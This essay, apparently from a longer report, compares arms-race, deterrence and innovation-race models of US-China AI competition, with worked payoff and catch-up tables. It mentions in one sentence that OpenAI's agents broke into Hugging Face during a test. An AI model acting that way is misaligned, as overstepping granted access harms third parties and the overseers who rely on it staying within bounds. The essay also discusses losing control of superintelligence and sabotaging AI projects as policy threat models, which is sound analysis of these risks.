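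Competition over AI models fits the pattern of a qualitative arms race well. A leading model usually falls behind within months, and a new method can let followers catch up, as happened with reasoning models. But the chips that trained the old models can also train the new ones, whereas Britain couldn't turn its old battleships into dreadnoughts. The leader in AI therefore keeps most of its hardware advantage when methods change.

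Developers need more chips to build better models, so AI competition has the rising costs of a quantitative arms race. Huntington feared that such costs would lead to war, but that doesn't follow for AI because investors bear most of them. If profits disappoint them, investors can stop paying without either government having won, lost or agreed to anything.

### Does the security dilemma fit better?

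Scharre prefers to describe military competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which a state makes others less safe by trying to protect itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
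| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: states arm out of fear and may strike first | States remain suspicious but can make themselves safe without threatening others as much |
| States can tell them apart | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but an aggressor may still attack | Safest |

AI belongs mostly in the top row. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix them or an intruder exploit them. From the outside, a data centre that serves shoppers looks the same as one that trains a military model. Scharre added in the 80,000 Hours interview that armies can count each other's aircraft and tanks, but may not find out whose software controls drone swarms better until they fight.

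Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on its use. A defender has to fix every software flaw because an intruder needs only one, but a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, using the same models an intruder could use. In Ukraine, drones let defenders see troops gathering for an assault, which Scharre thinks has helped to keep the front lines almost still.

The chip controls are probably the clearest security dilemma between the two governments. Washington wanted to keep advanced chips away from China's military, but the controls also threatened China's wider economy and strengthened Beijing's existing plan to make its own chips.

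Arming can be the right choice even in a security dilemma. Scharre cites Charles Glaser's argument that weakening a rival can be a sensible way to deter it, even if the rival arms in response. But the two sides' responses to each other can also leave both worse off. Scharre worries that armies will hand more decisions to machines to keep up with each other's speed, until humans can no longer control how a war escalates. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions addresses this fear, though only in general terms.

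He also worries that armies will skip tests to use new systems before their rivals do. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows how dangerous haste can be, but it's weak evidence that rivalry between countries causes haste, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

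### Could each side deter the other with sabotage?

If each side fears what the other might build, it may threaten to destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose making such threats the basis of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is supposed to work like this:

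1. One country appears to be close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others.
2. Its rivals fear for their survival and threaten to disable the project.
3. They can start with spying and secret sabotage, and move on to open cyberattacks. As a last resort, they can bomb data centres or power supplies.
4. Because every country expects this, none tries to build superintelligence alone.

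CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists two parts of the strategy besides deterrence: nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and similar groups, and competitiveness. Competitiveness is in tension with deterrence because a country that builds up its AI industry may look as if it is preparing to dominate.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared to use its nuclear weapons because the other could destroy it even after being attacked, but both still built thousands of them. The AI version has to stop a rival from building something, which makes it more like Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq responded by secretly trying to enrich uranium for a decade.

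There are several more practical objections:

- **Warning.** A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other. A country that waits for proof could be too late, and one that doesn't wait could attack an ordinary commercial project.
- **Effect.** Bombs can destroy chips, but developers can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. An attack might therefore gain only months.
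- **Escalation.** Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Minor sabotage is a more believable threat but might not stop anything.
- **Third countries.** Chinese developers rent chips in places such as Malaysia. An attack there would hit a country that isn't part of the contest, along with the data centre's other customers.
- **Vulnerability.** Deterrence works only if each side can still sabotage the other. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. But the better a company protects its models from thieves, the harder they may be to sabotage.

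In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, so governments should make those threats more predictable. The original strategy includes agreeing on which AI projects are acceptable and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

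That reply is persuasive if both governments expect superintelligence soon and believe it would be decisive. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise says the proposal depends on a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival. There is little public evidence of such fear in Beijing, where officials talk far more about using AI in factories and hospitals. A Chinese government that didn't expect superintelligence would have no reason to risk a war to prevent it, and an American lab would have no reason to hold back. The new dialogue between the two governments could provide better evidence if Beijing used it to say which American projects it would not tolerate.

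## Do models of innovation races fit better?

Innovation-race models explain the gap between American and Chinese developers better than arms-race models do, because they can include spillover. A simple catch-up model produces a steady lag, and shows why a short American pause wouldn't visibly slow Chinese labs. But the size of the lag isn't enough to work out how much the follower is learning. In other models, hurrying makes a disaster more likely. These help explain when rivals have reason to take risks, but most of them depend on a finish line that AI may not have.

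### A catch-up model

In 1966 the American economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps argued that a country advances faster the further it is behind the technological frontier, because it has more to adopt, and that education speeds up adoption. Later economists added the progress a follower makes by itself. For AI developers, the idea can be written as:

follower's pace = r + s × gap

Here r is the number of points a year the follower would gain on a capability index without learning from the leader, and s is the strength of spillover. The gap stops changing when the follower's pace equals the leader's pace, g:

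gap = (g − r) / s

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. If r is 5 and s is 2 (both invented), the gap settles at (15 − 5) / 2 = 5 points, or four months of the leader's progress. Other values give these results:

| Case | g | r | s | Gap in points | Lag in months | Follower's final pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
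| Spillover halves | 15 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Follower's own pace halves | 15 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.25 | 5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 15 | 2.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Leader slows | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 |
| Stronger follower, weaker spillover | 15 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Stronger follower, and leader slows | 8 | 10 | 1 | Follower overtakes | None | 10 |

As long as the follower stays behind, it eventually progresses at the same rate as the leader. This matches the record, but so would parallel progress without spillover, where r equals g. The two explanations differ in what happens after a shock widens the gap. If s is 2, half of the extra gap disappears in about four months, but without spillover all of it remains.

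In the model, if the leader in the starting case stopped completely for two weeks, the follower's pace would fall from 15 points a year to just under 14, far too small a change to see in a few releases. The fact that Chinese labs carried on during the pauses of 2026 is therefore weak evidence against spillover as well as the incentive effect.

If the leader stopped for good, the follower would take almost seven months to close a four-month gap, because it would have less to learn as it got closer. It would then continue at 5 points a year.

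The follower lags by four months in both the starting case and the stronger-follower case, but a leader that slows down keeps its lead only in the first. So we can't tell from the lag whether an American slowdown would let China take the lead. We would need to know how quickly Chinese labs could advance by themselves.

Export controls mainly lower r, and limits on distillation lower s. In this example, halving r adds one month to the lag and halving s adds four, but that comparison depends on the invented values. Chips probably affect s too, since a developer needs compute to use what it learns. The full effect would take time to appear. If spillover suddenly halved, the lag would grow from 4 months to about 5.6 after half a year and 6.5 after a year, and would eventually reach 8.

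Lowering s may be hard. Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that key ideas in AI would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

### What has to stay fixed?

The most important assumption is that r stays the same whatever the leader does. This rules out the incentive effect, since a follower that worked harder after a rival's advance would have a higher r. It also rules out lasting gains from experience, though Chinese engineers who have trained several large models may now need less help from American work than they did in 2023. AI systems that help with research could raise r further.

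There is some evidence that r has changed. Between March 2023 and June 2024 the American frontier rose only about three points a year. A follower that could gain five points a year by itself should eventually have passed it. No Chinese lab did, so r was probably lower then, although 15 months may not have been enough for labs that started far behind.

The model also assumes that the leader's pace, g, is independent of the follower. But OpenAI changed what it gave away after DeepSeek released R1, and Mistral and the Allen Institute adopted a Chinese training method. If leading American labs have gained from Chinese papers too, g depends partly on the follower, and blocking spillovers in both directions would slow both sides.

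### Can copying make everyone innovate more?

A leader that expects competitors to copy its discoveries has less reason to innovate, because it expects to earn less from each one. But in 2001 the economists Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers showed that a little copying can increase innovation.

In one model of innovation races, two firms in each industry improve their technology one step at a time, and the firm behind has to catch up before it can get ahead. Firms with equal technology compete hardest, because a single step puts either one ahead. Copying makes firms equal more often, so a little copying almost always speeds up innovation. Too much copying slows innovation, because leads don't last long enough to pay for the research.

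The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version, in which the leader rests until its rival draws level. These times are invented:

| Copying | Time for the follower to catch up | Time until one of two level firms gets ahead | Advances at the frontier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 24 months | 6 months | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| Heavy | 2 months | 20 months | 0.55 |

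When copying is heavy, the firms are level most of the time, but neither tries very hard to get ahead because its rival will copy any advance within two months.

American AI companies don't seem to have reached that point. Cheap Chinese models have pushed prices down, yet the largest American technology companies planned to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. If copying were destroying the reward for innovation, we would expect them to cut back. Companies could also respond to copying by keeping their best models in-house for longer.

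Chinese copying is also probably not what keeps American labs innovating. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are close to level, so any that slowed down would fall behind the others, however large its lead over China. The model may fit competition within each country better than competition between countries.

### What happens when hurrying is dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added the risk of disaster. They imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI:

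1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

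Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety times e. The cost is that its AI is slightly more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

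safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this. More teams, more enmity or a smaller spread of capability all increase the risk. The paper gives formulas for two other cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. With μ = 2, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
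|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, but it wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader gambles whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. With two teams and full enmity, doubling μ cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level if each team knows only its own capability, but only to a little over half if capabilities are public.

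Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

One result is that when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's revised policy on pausing and Amodei's argument about how far democracies can slow down both follow similar reasoning.

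The rest of the set-up is much less like the AI industry. In the model, there is one prize, and the race ends when a team wins it. AI companies release new systems every few months, customers can switch, and a company that has an accident can stop and fix the problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do in 2026. Teams in the model also never learn from each other. The model best describes what developers might do if they believed that the next system would decide everything.

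### Is it safer for rivals to know where they stand?

Public tests now show roughly how far apart developers are, so it matters whether this knowledge really increases the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object that Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the highest score win for certain. Research also involves luck, so they give the weaker side a chance. If k is a side's capability minus its safety, then with two sides:

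chance that the first wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety adds more to the chance of winning. When capabilities are public, rivals may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing only your own capability.

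If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. The assumption that either side can cause a disaster fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner can, because AI systems can do harm before anyone has won. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is less convincing than their mathematics. They attribute the American missile build-up to poor information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 American officials had learned that the Soviets had only four, while the United States had about 40. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after officials discovered the mistake.

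Nobody has measured m for AI. Leading companies keep overtaking one another, and none has turned a lead into permanent control of the market, which suggests the race hasn't been very decisive so far. If so, publishing test results probably makes the race safer. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world would assume a much higher m and could reach the opposite conclusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, because it makes cutting corners look more rewarding than it is.

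### When does a laggard gamble?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled a race between two states that gain knowledge at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough reaches a level at which the technology is safe, unless its rival wins first.

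A laggard takes the risk only if losing would be very bad and its technology has a fair chance of winning. A one-turn version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster does the laggard 1 unit of harm, using its technology now carries an 11% risk of disaster, and it will certainly lose if it waits.

| Cost of losing | Chance that the gamble wins | Expected cost of gambling | Cost of waiting | Choice |
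|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.1 | Wait |

So a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, helping it catch up can lower the risk, because it could then compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a wide gap is safer, because the laggard does nothing dangerous until it catches up. Hatz's review sums up the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors and leaves out the case in which a close race is safer.

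Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the chance of a disaster, because both states would start using a version they had been avoiding. Once both are using it, reducing its risk further makes a disaster less likely.

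This behaviour is hard to find among AI developers. ChinaTalk sees haste in Chinese releases, as the model would predict for a capable laggard. But the haste has an obvious commercial explanation, and Zhipu did hold back GLM-5.3 for safety tests. The best-known accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are ahead. That may be because more capable models can do more damage, or because American companies disclosed more.

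The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. A company that is behind in sales may release an AI system early, but it doesn't have a government's reasons for accepting a shared disaster.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon with that phrase in its title. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too.

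They start from what supporters of racing believe, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer too:

- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished.
- A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it.
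- Whoever controlled the system inside the winning country could overthrow that country's government.

Spying makes the first danger harder to avoid. Racing achieves nothing if rivals can keep up by stealing the research, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

Using the payoffs in the paper, each state faces this choice:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
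| It races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty wouldn't need perfect inspections.

The answer depends on the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 12 to a government, because it was confident of controlling superintelligence and wanted to dominate the world, it would race whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, each side would have to be at least 72% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, but their table puts it only one point below a race.

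One of their examples shows how a cautious government could still decide to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If both outcomes are equally bad for them, they will build it. They would hold back only if they could get the chance of China building it below 10%, so a way to check on China could change their decision even if they feared China no less.

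Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger it. For example, an inspector who comes to confirm that a base has no banned missiles also sees what else is there. Related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements are easiest when military and civilian uses look different and the technology isn't spread through the whole economy.

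General AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need very large data centres that are visible by satellite, and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. I find this the weakest part of their argument, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman accept that monitoring would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

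It also isn't clear that the two governments are playing this game. Rendall and colleagues point out that secrecy and technology controls are less strict than in the nuclear arms race, and they take Washington's approval of H200 sales as a sign that the United States hasn't raced consistently. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming would see a treaty mainly as a limit on useful technology.

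*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes another way to secure restraint, a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the benefit of leading is large, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. In AI, an American government would have to persuade companies to share work they own, even as it tries to reduce what China learns.

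### What do third-party suppliers change?

None of these race models includes a TSMC, a Malaysian data centre or a smuggler, but suppliers affect several of the quantities in them.

A supplier can increase the number of racers. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with full enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. So far, third parties have mostly supplied developers that were already racing. The Gulf states could become new racers if they used their planned data centres to train leading models, and open weights give them a better starting point. But so few factories make advanced chips that the suppliers also limit how many serious racers there can be.

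Chips can also turn a weak laggard into a capable one, which is the most dangerous kind in Stafford and colleagues' model if enmity is high. A supplier that helps a laggard part of the way could increase the risk, while one that helps it draw level could reduce it. Export controls, likewise, might push a rival out of the race or leave it just far enough behind to gamble. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn third countries against trying to manage the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

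Finally, suppliers affect the value of restraint. In the catch-up model, chips from third countries raise r, so a leader that slows down is more likely to be overtaken. In the trust dilemma, a state has to trust every other possible racer to hold back. Suppose each one is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, and being left behind is worth −20. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three others, which is just enough to justify holding back too, but 66% with four, at which point racing looks better. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore be more stable if it also covered the countries that make and host the chips.

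### The models and the record

The catch-up model fits the record best, but it has two parameters that can be adjusted to fit almost any steady lag. The models that include danger make more specific predictions about safety, but there is much less evidence about safety to test them against.

| Model | What fits | What doesn't fit, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | The lag is fairly steady, both sides sped up at nearly the same time, and Chinese labs carried on through short pauses | Developers also learn from followers, and parallel progress could produce the same lag |
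| Copying and innovation | American spending has risen while Chinese labs copied | American labs have strong rivals at home and can't rest when China falls behind |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead | No release has ended the race, and companies paused after accidents |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Labs that aren't in the lead can cause accidents too, and luck affects research | Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is |
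| Stafford and colleagues | Chinese labs tend to release models sooner after finishing them | The best-known accidents happened at leading American labs |
| Katzke and Futerman | Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI safety | Neither has accepted limits on training, and Beijing may not expect superintelligence soon |
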